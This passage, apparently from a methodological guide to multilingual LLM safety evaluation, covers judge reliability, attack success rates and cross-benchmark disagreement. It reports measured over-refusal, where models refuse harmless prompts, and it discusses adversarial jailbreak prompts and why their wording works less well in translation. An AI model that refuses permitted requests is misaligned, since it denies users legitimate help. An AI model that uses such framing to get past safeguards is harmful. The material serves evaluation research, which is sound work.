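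The choice of translation system mattered about as much as the decision to translate. When two systems translated the same answers, the resulting labels matched for only 72.6% to 90.4% of them. It's therefore risky to grade English answers directly and all others through translation, because translation adds errors that the English grades don't have.

### Measuring agreement with people

Raw agreement is flattering when most answers are safe. If a person and a judge each label 5% of answers unsafe at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

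$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, 95% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.47.

Kappa becomes unstable when unsafe answers are very rare. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the two judges agreed on 99.2% of GPT-5.4-mini's answers, but kappa was 0.08. One judge flagged five answers and the other flagged 19, with only one in common.

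The F1 score ignores safe answers that the judge labels correctly. It combines the judge's sensitivity with its precision $P$, the share of its unsafe labels that are right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2Ps}{P+s}$$

In the opening example, the judge's F1 is 0.89 in English and 0.78 in Swahili. F1 doesn't distinguish between missing unsafe answers and flagging safe ones, two errors that distort the ASR in opposite directions.

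The table gives recent results, including some from two benchmarks for South Asian languages, *IndicSafe* (2026) and *IndicSafeEval* (2026).

| Source | Judge | Human-labelled sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 300 answers, ten languages | 93.2% and 96.6% for two people; kappa 0.80 and 0.83 |
| *XL-SafetyBench*, adversarial prompts | GPT-5.2 | 700 answers, seven countries | 82.9%; kappa 0.66 |
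| *XL-SafetyBench*, taboo scenarios | GPT-5.2 | 350 answers, seven countries | 87.6%; kappa 0.75 |
| Zhou and colleagues, refusal | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 185 answers | 98.4%; kappa 0.92 |
| Zhou and colleagues, unsafe content | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 185 answers | 96.2%; kappa 0.78 |
| *IndicSafe* | GPT-4o | 5% sample, 12 languages | kappa about 0.64 |
| *IndicSafeEval* | A language model | Hindi, Bengali and Marathi | kappa 0.84, 0.84 and 0.81 |

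GPT-5.2 has a kappa of at least 0.80 in one study and 0.66 in another, so a good result on one benchmark doesn't validate a judge for the next. Adversarial prompts probably produce more partly helpful answers, which are harder to label than plain refusals.

Combined figures can also hide differences between languages. *XL-SafetyBench* pools its results over seven countries and has no human check for France, Indonesia or Türkiye. To test whether judge errors could change the findings, the team flipped labels at random 1,000 times, and the ranking of models stayed stable. As the paper acknowledges, this test doesn't rule out systematic bias, such as a judge that is consistently more lenient in Arabic.

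Zhang and colleagues report kappa by language, averaged over two evaluators. It is 0.96 in English, 0.73 in both Chinese and Bengali, and 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili. The 1.00 scores are less convincing because the evaluation relied on Google Translate for those three languages. Native speakers took part only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali. With only 30 answers per language, one or two changed labels could also move kappa a great deal.

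### A judge chosen for English

Lee and colleagues found that judges chosen for their performance in English can do worse in another language. Two people answered 1,489 of the benchmark's yes-or-no questions about harmful content and agreed with a kappa of 0.874. The panel of judges that did best on the original English prompts had an F1 of 0.882 on them but only 0.754 on the localised Korean ones. The drop is about as large as in the opening example, where the judge's errors created a false gap of 2 points.

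A different panel reached 0.855 on the localised Korean prompts, so the Korean answers could be graded, but the English panel was a poor choice for them. Both winning scores are probably a little high, because the team used the same labels to pick the best of 2,024 panels and to score them. For the final benchmark, the team used a panel of one Korean, one American and one Chinese model, which scored between 0.783 and 0.864 on the four versions of the prompts.

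Judges also appear to be inconsistent across languages on tasks other than safety. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) compared models' verdicts on the same material in different languages. Verdicts matched the English ones more closely in European languages than in Arabic or Telugu. On one question-answering test, kappa with English ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 for Spanish and German, which were among the languages that agreed most with English.

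*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges. Twenty-three of them compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. Eight made no such comparison, and three of those used the judge to grade low-resource languages.

### A procedure for checking the judge

A tester can find and correct uneven judge error in four steps:

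1. Draw a sample of answers in every language, from both before and after tuning. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing error rates from one model on another assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both, and tuning may change the answers enough to break that assumption.
2. Have two native speakers per language label the sample with the judge's own instructions. They shouldn't see the judge's labels, which could influence them.
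3. Calculate the judge's sensitivity and false-flag rate separately for each language, and use them to correct the ASR.
4. Grade all the answers again with a judge from another model family, preferably one unrelated to the model under test.

A small random sample may contain hardly any unsafe answers. The agreement figures from Zhou and colleagues imply that only about 15 of their 185 answers were unsafe. Oversampling answers the judge flagged helps, but the tester then has to weight the results.

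Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 Swahili answers as unsafe. Native speakers check all 100, plus 100 of the other 900, and find 80 unsafe answers in the first group and three in the second. Each answer in the second group stands for nine, so the judge missed about 27 unsafe answers. Its sensitivity is 80 out of 107, or 75%. Without the weighting, it would appear to be 80 out of 83, or 96%. Even the weighted estimate is rough, since finding three unsafe answers in 100 is compatible with a sensitivity from about 50% to 93%. Checking 500 of the unflagged answers and finding 15 unsafe would narrow the range to roughly 65% to 84%.

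The correction can fail when the labelled sample is small or the judge is weak. If $s$ is close to $f$, the formula divides by a number near zero, so a small error in either rate changes the result greatly. The corrected rate can also be negative if the reported ASR is lower than the estimated false-flag rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented recommendations, estimated one error rate on one dataset from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In such cases it's better to report the uncorrected ASR along with the judge's errors in the sample. When the sample is large enough, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

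Using a second judge shows how much the results depend on the first. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini's rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. But two judges can agree and both be wrong. On the adversarial prompts in *XL-SafetyBench*, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 agreed with each other (kappa of 0.84) more than with people (0.59 and 0.69), so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

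If the two judges give different language gaps, the tester can calculate the gap from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues did this for their finding that Korean prompts produced less harmful answers. Based on the human labels, answers to Korean prompts were less harmful for all five models they checked, although the difference was statistically significant for only two.

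## Calculating the gap between languages

Once every answer has a label, a tester has to choose how to express the gap between languages. For a finished model, the usual scores are the difference from English, the ratio to English, the rate in the worst language and the spread across languages. These scores can rank the same models differently, as three invented models show.

| Model | ASR, English | ASR, Thai | ASR, Swahili | Swahili minus English | Swahili ÷ English | Worst language | Range |
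|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% | 10% | 8 points | 5.0 | 10% | 8 points |
| B | 10% | 11% | 18% | 8 points | 1.8 | 18% | 8 points |
| C | 6% | 10% | 2% | −4 points | 0.3 | 10% | 8 points |

Models A and B have the same difference between their rates of unsafe answers in Swahili and English, but model A gives unsafe answers five times as often in Swahili as in English, and model B only 1.8 times as often. The difference is better for estimating how many extra unsafe answers to expect. The ratio is more useful for judging how far Swahili lags behind English when both rates are low, but it is also unstable at low rates. If a model gives one unsafe answer in English, a second one halves the ratio, and if it gives none, the ratio is undefined.

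The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts safe or unsafe answers. If the tester counts safe answers, the Swahili rate is 92% of the English rate for model A and 91% for model B, so the two models look almost identical.

Averaging over languages can hide a gap. Model C is 4 points less safe in Thai than in English and 4 points safer in Swahili, so its average difference from English is zero. The range (the highest rate minus the lowest) shows that C's safety varies by language, but it is the same for all three models and doesn't identify the worst language.

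### Agreement on individual prompts

Two languages can have equal failure rates but fail on different prompts, as the M-ALERT results showed. If each language fails on 10 of 100 prompts, with no failed prompts in common, their labels match on 80% of prompts. The expected match by chance is 82%, so Cohen's kappa is slightly negative.

*IndicSafe* uses 500 prompts on South Asian topics such as caste, religion and regional politics. The prompts were written in English, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Nepali. Ten models answered them, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. For the same model and prompt, the labels matched across all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

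The paper concludes that identical prompts get different safety judgments in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. One odd label out of 12 is enough to break exact agreement, so this doesn't mean that switching from Hindi to Tamil usually changes the label. If each language independently received a prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would match in about 12.8% of cases, but any given pair would match in a little over 70%. Exact agreement tends to fall as a benchmark adds languages, so the paper's figure isn't comparable with the 89.4% that Friedrich and colleagues found for one model over five languages and two labels.

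Using four labels probably lowers the 12.8% figure further. GPT-4o was told to label an appropriate refusal "safe" but could also choose a separate "refusal" label, so the same refusal could receive either. Models could write at most 200 tokens, and an answer cut off by that limit could be labeled ambiguous. Many models need more tokens for scripts such as Odia and Kannada, which may partly explain why ambiguous labels were especially common in those languages. A quarter of the prompts are harmless controls, so the 12.8% doesn't measure agreement on harmful requests alone. For harmful requests, the paper reports 63.3% on a looser majority measure.

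Entropy is less sensitive to a single odd label. If $p_k$ is the share of languages in which a prompt's answer received label $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With four labels, entropy ranges from 0, when every language has the same label, to 2, when the labels are evenly split. If one of 12 languages has a different label from the rest, entropy is 0.41, and if two share a different label, it is 0.65. The averages in *IndicSafe* range from 0.51 for Grok-3 to 1.35 for Mistral 7B.

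A model can be consistent across languages and still perform badly. Qwen 1.5 7B had the smallest spread in its share of "safe" labels, with a standard deviation of 4 points across languages, compared with 7 for Grok-3. But only 4.6% of Qwen's answers were labelled safe and 49.5% were labelled unsafe, compared with 83.7% and 1.0% for Grok-3. Qwen's rate of safe answers was so low that it had little room to vary.

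### Sampling error

The prompts in a benchmark are a small sample of the harmful requests people could make, and another sample would give a somewhat different rate. For a measured rate $p$ on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With MultiJail's 315 prompts, an unsafe answer rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2.6% to 7.4%. If two languages both have rates near 5% and the tester treats them as separate samples, a gap of less than about 3.4 points could easily be due to chance. Even a model that gives no unsafe answers to the 315 prompts could have a true rate of nearly 1%.

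Picking out the worst language makes measurement error a bigger problem. Suppose ten languages all have a true rate of 5%, with independent errors. On average, the highest measured rate would be about 6.9% and the lowest about 3.1%, a range of nearly 4 percentage points where no gap exists.

A result can also look more precise than it is when many prompts are versions of the same request. *XL-SafetyBench* has 450 adversarial prompts per country, made from three versions each of 150 requests. MSafeTemp's nearly 2,900 translated prompts per language come from 200 HarmBench requests. Versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. One remedy is a bootstrap over the original requests. The tester draws requests at random with replacement, keeps all the versions of each, recalculates the gap, and repeats this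 many times to see how much the gap varies.

Parallel prompts allow a more sensitive comparison. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 16 of 315 prompts in English and 28 in Thai, a gap of 3.8 points. If the tester treats the languages as separate samples, the gap has a standard error of 2.0 points and isn't quite significant at the usual 5% level. But suppose 14 of the prompts fail in both languages, which leaves 2 that fail only in English and 14 that fail only in Thai. McNemar's test uses only the 16 prompts whose results differ between the languages. If these prompts were equally likely to fail in either language, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the gap is probably real.

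The result depends on how many failures the two languages share. If they shared none, the split would be 28 to 16, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. Readers couldn't tell how many failures were shared if only the two totals were published.

### Several answers to the same prompt

Most chat systems choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to every prompt.

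Collecting several answers per prompt reduces the noise from this randomness but not the error from having only 315 prompts. If each source contributed half of the variance at a 5% rate, ten answers per prompt would cut the standard error from 1.2 to 0.9 points. Using ten times as many independent prompts, with one answer each, would cut it to 0.4 points with the same total number of answers. Adding prompts is therefore usually more effective than adding answers per prompt, though good prompts are much harder to obtain.

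A tester with several answers per prompt can average them, or count a prompt as failed if any answer is unsafe. These rules measure very different things, because under the second, more answers make failure more likely. If each answer has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per prompt and the other had one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

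The choice of metric can create a gap between languages with the same average rate of unsafe answers. Suppose that in English a model always gives unsafe answers to 2 of 100 prompts and never to the rest, while in Swahili it has a 2% chance of giving an unsafe answer to each prompt. The average rate is 2% in both languages. But over ten tries per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer is 2% in English and about 18% in Swahili. A similar effect may occur in practice, since Zhang and colleagues found more prompts with mixed results in low-resource languages, and the fewest in English.

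Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, which requires clearly defining the requests, what counts as unsafe, the test conditions and how attempts are combined. They must also measure those quantities accurately. If the aim is to isolate the effect of language, comparing English prompts with harder local ones in Swahili may fail the first condition, and adding more prompts wouldn't fix this.

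The second condition fails when a judge makes more errors in one language than another, or when supposedly harmful prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts from one benchmark's political activities category against the company policy the prompts were meant to violate. They found that answering would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven and was acceptable for two. MultiJail has a similar problem, which translation carries into every language.

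### Safe answers that aren't refusals

Non-engagement counts as safe under ASR, but *XL-SafetyBench* reports it separately as the "neutral-safe rate". This rate was close to zero for the ten leading models but often high among the 27 models made for particular countries. The table shows four of the 27, each tested in its own country's language. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out non-engagement, as Shen and colleagues did in their harmful rate.

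| Model | Language | ASR | Non-engagement | Refusals | Unsafe share of relevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | French | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% | 22% |
| Kumru-2B | Turkish | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% | 32% |
| Param2-17B | Hindi | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 89% |
| Sarvam-105B | Hindi | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 35% |

Param2 is safer than Sarvam in Hindi when judged by ASR. But Param2 refused only 3.1% of the requests, and its relevant answers were nearly always unsafe. If its developers improved its Hindi without changing anything else, its ASR could rise sharply.

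Among the 27 models, ASR and non-engagement had a correlation of −0.81. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring method, because an answer can't be counted as both unsafe and irrelevant. If every model refused 20% of requests, the other two rates would add up to 80%, and the correlation would be −1 whatever the reason for the irrelevant answers. The breakdown for each model is therefore better evidence than the correlation. Of the seven local models with an ASR below 35%, four failed to engage more often than they refused. CroissantLLM and Kumru also scored slightly below chance on a multiple-choice knowledge test, which makes weak language ability a likely explanation for their results.

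Missing answers can also affect a model's ASR. The team excluded 100 of CroissantLLM's 450 answers, mainly because the prompts were too long for the model. Counting them all as unsafe, the most pessimistic assumption, would raise its ASR from 8.0% to 28.4%. Across all 27 models, the same assumption barely changes the correlation, which becomes −0.79.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can also achieve a low ASR by refusing harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues tested for this by filling MSafeTemp's templates with harmless words, so that the benign prompts closely resemble the harmful ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had an ASR of 0.4% on the translated HarmBench prompts but refused 31.8% of the benign ones. Qwen3.5 27B had the same ASR but refused 3.5% of the benign prompts.

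The figure for gpt-oss-20b may be too high, because human raters disputed 35% of the benign labels, and those prompts could in principle account for all of its refusals. But the disputed labels don't explain why Qwen refused far less, since it was given the same prompts and gave just as few unsafe answers.

Over-refusal rates can also differ between languages. In *IndicSafe*, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless control prompts in Punjabi and 30.4% in Bengali. With 125 such prompts per language, the 31-point gap is much too large to be sampling error.

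Testers should report refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests in every language. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in both English and Swahili, but refuses 5% of harmless ones in English and 60% in Swahili. Its refusal rate on harmful requests is the same in both languages, but it is much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Swahili. Testers still need to score language consistency separately.

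### Separating the causes of a gap

An unsafe answer in Swahili may come from a model that is unsafe in general, a request that is hard to refuse in any language, a weakness that many models share in Swahili, or a problem with that particular prompt in Swahili. The statistical model that Zhang and colleagues used to examine MultiJail's translations is designed to separate these causes. It comes from item response theory, a method that testing organisations use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is

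$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

As in the DPO formula, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- $\theta_j$, the model's safety in the reference language, English
- $\delta_{jL}$, how much safer or less safe that model is in language $L$
- $\beta_i$, how difficult the prompt is to answer safely in English
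- $\gamma_L$, the difficulty that the language adds for all models and prompts
- $\tau_{iL}$, the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this language
- $\alpha_i$, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

The three terms that depend on language are zero for English. If a hypothetical model has a safety of 1.5 and a prompt has a difficulty of 0.2 and an $\alpha$ of 2, the probability of a safe answer in English is $\sigma(2 \times 1.3)$, or 93%. The table adds the Swahili terms one at a time.

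| Term added | Value | Probability of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (English) | | 93% |
| Language difficulty, $\gamma$ | 0.3 | 88% |
| Extra difficulty of the prompt in Swahili, $\tau$ | 0.8 | 60% |
| The model's own adjustment for Swahili, $\delta$ | −0.3 | 45% |

Most of the fall occurs because the prompt is harder in Swahili, so a tester would check the translation first. A large negative $\delta$ would instead suggest a problem with that model's training.

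The scale also changes how the invented models at the start of this section compare. Model A goes from 2% to 10% unsafe answers, a shift of about 1.7 in log-odds, the units inside $\sigma$. Going from 10% to 18% is a shift of only 0.7. Model A therefore has the larger gap on this scale, as it does by the ratio.

### How well the separation works

The data alone can't fully separate the language term from each prompt's extra difficulty in that language. If every prompt is 0.5 harder in Swahili, the language term could be 0.5 with no extra difficulty for any prompt, or it could be zero with 0.5 extra difficulty for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose behaviour seemed to change least between languages and held their extra difficulty close to zero. For the other prompts, the method keeps extra difficulty near zero unless there is strong evidence against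 this in the data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of anchors on simulated data. When half of the prompts were harder outside English, all by the same amount, 60% of the chosen anchors should not have been anchors, which is worse than picking at random. In simulations closer to the real data, the share of wrong anchors ranged from 3% to 27%, depending on how many prompts behaved differently across languages. But they took the size of those differences from their own fitted model, so the more realistic test is partly circular.

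The fitted model predicts well whether an answer is safe, as measured by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen safe answer as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. On answers held out at random, AUC was 0.94 with the prompt-by-language term and 0.89 without it. When a whole language was held out, AUC was 0.875. When a whole model family was held out, the fitted model's AUC was 0.834, lower than the 0.863 from a simple table of how often other models answered each prompt safely in each language.

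The estimates for individual prompts need more caution. When the team used other reference languages, the list of the 100 prompt-and-language pairs with the most extra difficulty changed considerably. On average, two such lists shared 38% of all the pairs that appeared in either. The ranking of models by safety changed much less.

Zhang and colleagues also report that extra difficulty is greatest for concrete crimes such as theft, which averaged 4.0 among the top 100 pairs. One car-theft prompt accounts for much of that average, because it appears in the list in at least seven languages and has a known mistranslation in Bengali. The other theft entries average about 2.1, slightly below the discrimination entries (2.2). Weapons and fraud, at 2.7 and 2.8, are better evidence for the pattern.

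Using a single safety term per model also assumes that a model that is good at refusing one kind of harmful request is good at refusing others. Zhang and colleagues found strong support for this on MultiJail, but only borderline support on XSafety. The method also needs answers from many models, so a team with only one model, before and after tuning, couldn't estimate all these terms from its own results.

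### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. For each configuration, they collected ten answers to each of MultiJail's 315 prompts in each of ten languages, or about 1.9 million responses in total.

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. If language made no difference, chance would produce about six. The 22 are not independent, because they consist of all 16 Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's. If each model is counted once, 6 of 16 were least safe in English, which is nearly the same proportion. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so its ranking of languages may depend on a few prompts.

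Grok's gap is much larger. Its average rate of unsafe answers was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the versions that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. In the item response model, this gap reflects unusually low safety in English, with mostly positive adjustments for other languages. GPT models, by contrast, were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

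Averaging over models would have hidden this split. English had the highest rate of unsafe answers across all 61 configurations combined, but 39 of them were less safe in at least one other language than in English. Grok's high rates probably account for much of that average.

On XSafety, with one answer per prompt, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English. This group included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than the group on MultiJail. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't specific to MultiJail, but weaker evidence about which models show it.

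Grok might have looked safer in low-resource languages only because it didn't understand the prompts. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to check Grok's Javanese, Swahili, Bengali and English answers for signs of incomprehension. These signs appeared in 2.2% of the answers in the three low-resource languages. Removing those answers changed each rate by less than 1 point, and English remained 6 to 10 points less safe than the other three.

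This makes it unlikely that the explanation is a complete failure to understand the prompts, but the check counted every refusal of a harmful request as a sign of understanding, so a model that recognised one alarming word and refused would have passed. MultiJail also has no matched harmless prompts, so the results don't show whether Grok is better at recognising harmful requests in Bengali or just refuses more requests of every kind.

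## Checking the verdict on a second benchmark

Even a carefully measured gap between languages on one benchmark can shrink or reverse on another with the same model. This happened when Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the 8B Llama model they had tuned only on English pairs, using RefusEU's harmful requests and the toxic texts in RTP-LX. The table averages ASR over RefusEU's six high-resource and six low-resource languages.

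| Benchmark | Languages | ASR before | ASR after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefusEU | High-resource | 59.77% | 1.76% | 97.1% |
| RefusEU | Low-resource | 58.99% | 3.29% | 94.4% |
| RTP-LX | High-resource | 20.55% | 1.56% | 92.4% |
| RTP-LX | Low-resource | 15.69% | 0.42% | 97.3% |

On RefusEU, English tuning worked slightly less well in the low-resource languages, where the tuned model gave unsafe answers almost twice as often as in the high-resource ones. On RTP-LX, it worked better in the low-resource languages, where the tuned model's ASR was about a quarter of its ASR in the high-resource ones. Leaving English out of the high-resource group doesn't change the direction of either result.

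### Refusing a request and continuing a text

The two benchmarks test different skills. On RefusEU, the model has to recognise a harmful request and decline it. On RTP-LX, it only has to continue a text harmlessly, so a bland or irrelevant continuation is enough. The tuned model also answered only about half of RefusEU's low-resource prompts in the right language. If it did the same on RTP-LX, that may have helped its score, because a model that continues a Slovak text in English is less likely to repeat the insults in it.

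The difference matters for individual languages. After balanced training, the 8B model's ASR on RTP-LX was 2.61% in Slovak and 1.88% in Spanish, so the two languages look about equally safe. On RefusEU, its ASR was 9.23% in Slovak and zero in Spanish.

For some models, both benchmarks show a gap, but its size differs. Meta's own chat version of the 8B model had an ASR 34 points higher in Latvian than in English on RefusEU, and 8 points higher on RTP-LX.

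Krasnodębska and colleagues also used PolygloToxicityPrompts, and they describe the toxicity results as broadly consistent across training mixes, with every tuned model below 5%. (One score is slightly above that, at 5.44% for Italian on RTP-LX.) But averaged over the eight languages that PolygloToxicityPrompts shares with RefusEU, the best mix on each benchmark was the worst on the other. The mix without English had the lowest ASR on RefusEU (1.5%) and the highest on PolygloToxicityPrompts (3.3%), while the mix of high-resource languages had the highest on RefusEU (2.4%) and the lowest on PolygloToxicityPrompts (2.5%). These differences are small and come from single training runs, so they could easily be noise.

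The toxicity tests covered only the 8B models. The 70B model that gave unsafe answers to 19.80% of Slovenian requests after English-only tuning might also have looked safe on RTP-LX, but nobody has published RTP-LX results for it.

### Same method, different source prompts

Two benchmarks can also give conflicting results when both consist of harmful requests. Besides the HarmBench set, Neuwinger and colleagues built a second MSafeTemp test set from 500 prompts in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and graded responses to both sets with the same judge. The second set covers 44 languages rather than 60. The table shows how ASR changed between the original English prompts and the translated ones.

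| Model | HarmBench prompts | WildGuard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% to 4.2% | 0.8% to 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% to 5.3% | 6.7% to 5.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% to 10.1% | 4.3% to 10.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% to 13.0% | 3.2% to 14.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% to 13.7% | 2.8% to 10.7% |

Gemma appears somewhat less safe in translation on WildGuard prompts, with no clear difference on HarmBench. On WildGuard, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of unsafe answers is 0.2% to 1.6% in English and 2.6% to 4.0% in translation, so the increase is probably real. On HarmBench, the rate is lower in translation, but the English rate is based on only 13 unsafe answers. Its interval of 3.5% to 10.0% includes nearly all of the interval for the translated prompts (3.3% to 5.2%).

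Wording probably explains part of the disagreement. A HarmBench prompt is usually a single plain request, while many WildGuard prompts are adversarial, framed to get past safeguards. When Neuwinger and colleagues paraphrased the templates without changing the language, ASR rose for all seven leading models on WildGuard, by up to 3.7 points, but not on HarmBench. Translation also changes the wording, so it could have a similar effect.

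The models may also have been trained on the English originals. The WildGuard test prompts come from the training portion of WildGuardMix, and at least one public instruction dataset, Dolci, contains material derived from it. If Gemma was trained on those prompts, the increase after translation would exaggerate the effect of language. Outsiders can't check this, because Google doesn't publish Gemma's training data.

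Olmo and Llama 3.1 8B both had a larger gap on HarmBench than on WildGuard, so WildGuard prompts do not always produce the larger gap. Llama's ASR rose from 9.9% with English templates to 15.9% over all languages on HarmBench but barely changed on WildGuard (10.7% to 10.5%).

### One round of tuning on five tests

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested their tuned models on several outside benchmarks. The table follows the 8B chat model from Apertus through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, both with MSafeTemp data. Lower scores are safer in every row, but the rows don't all use the same scale.

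| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts, multilingual | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| WildGuard prompts, multilingual | 10.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| MultiJail, outside English | 2.1 | 2.3 | not reported |
| Aya red-teaming | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | 4.7 | 11.7 | 5.8 |

Someone who stopped after supervised fine-tuning could report that the model had become much safer, had hardly changed or had become much more toxic, depending on the row, because the rows measure different things. The HarmBench and WildGuard scores are attack success rates on harmful requests made with the same template method as the training data, so the training closely resembled the test. PolygloToxicityPrompts measures the toxicity of the model's continuations of web text, which refusal training doesn't directly address.

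The general instruction data in the training mix is the most likely cause of the rise in toxicity. It made up 73.5% of the training signal, and the safety data made up the rest. Training the Apertus base model on the full mix lowered its PolygloToxicityPrompts score from 45.9 to 14.4, while training it on the safety data alone lowered the score to 3.2. Four other base models scored between 1.5 and 3.7 after training on the safety data alone. The chat model had already reached 4.7 through its developers' own tuning, and the new general data seems to have undone some of that improvement.

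The drawback of leaving out the general data is a lower score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The base model tuned only on safety data scored 52.6, compared with 59.1 for the one tuned on the full mix.

The MultiJail result differs because the chat model started at 2.1%, which left little room for improvement. The increase to 2.3% is about six answers out of 2,835, which is weak evidence that the tuning failed or did harm.

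### Harmless prompts can disagree too

Measured over-refusal also depends on the benchmark. Before any MSafeTemp tuning, the Apertus chat model refused 82.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a large English set of requests that sound harmful but are meant to be acceptable. It refused 8.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a smaller English set built for the same purpose, and 0.3% of the harmless cybersecurity requests in CyberSecEval.

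Tuning can move a model's refusal rates on two benchmarks in opposite directions. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 8.9% to 3.0% on MSafeTemp's harmless English prompts in the WildGuard set, but rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench.

Llama's training data included harmless prompts built like the MSafeTemp ones, which should have helped it on that test. OR-Bench has a different problem, because a judge model used by Neuwinger and colleagues labelled about 20% of its prompts harmful. If those labels are right, an ideal model would refuse about a fifth of OR-Bench, and the original score of 4.6% was too low. The tuned model's 24.8% could then be close to ideal, or it could consist largely of refusals of harmless prompts. To find out which, a tester would have to score the harmful and harmless prompts separately.

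### Adversarial wording and plain requests

Prompt style had a large effect in *ROK-FORTRESS*, where adversarial prompts produced answers about 10 points less harmful in Korean than in English. The gap appeared in all four areas of harm, ranging from 7.9 points for chemical, biological and other weapons to 12.9 for leaks of sensitive information. A second benchmark that covered new topics but used the same kind of adversarial wording might well have confirmed the result.

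Lee and colleagues changed the style instead. For each of the 1,235 tasks, a language model reduced the prompt to one or two short sentences stating its central request, and removed everything designed to get past safeguards. Human reviewers checked the results, and the team again prepared versions in both languages and with both sets of local references. The same 14 models then answered the plain requests.

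On average, the models complied with 9.6% of the plain requests, and the reduction in Korean shrank to 0.9 points. That average combines groups of models that behaved differently. A positive number in the table means the models were safer in Korean.

| Models | Adversarial prompts: fall in risk score | Plain requests: fall in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Five closed models | 4.0 points | 4.5 points |
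| Five open models | 13.7 points | −6.0 points |

The closed models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) stayed safer in Korean. The open ones, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, ranged from much safer in Korean to less safe, and earlier studies of translated prompts would predict the less safe result. Of the four models made in Korea, HyperCLOVA X complied 15.0 points less often in Korean and Kanana 2 7.1 points less often, while the other two showed almost no difference.

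Lee and colleagues think that experts had fitted the adversarial wording to English while refining it on Gemini, GPT, Claude and Llama models. Such prompts can depend on details of phrasing, pacing and cultural reference that a translator can't fully reproduce, so the Korean version keeps the harmful intent but loses some of what made the prompt work. A plain request loses much less in translation, so it better shows how a model's safeguards compare in the two languages. On this view, the open models' safety in Korean came from the weakened prompts, whereas the closed models treat Korean itself as a sign of risk.

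The explanation is convincing for the open models, since removing the adversarial wording reversed their result, but it's less complete for the closed ones. Three of the four model families used to refine the prompts are closed, so if the wording had been fitted to particular models, removing it should have changed the closed models' results the most. The wording may instead have been fitted to English in general, with the greatest effect on models whose safeguards were already weaker.

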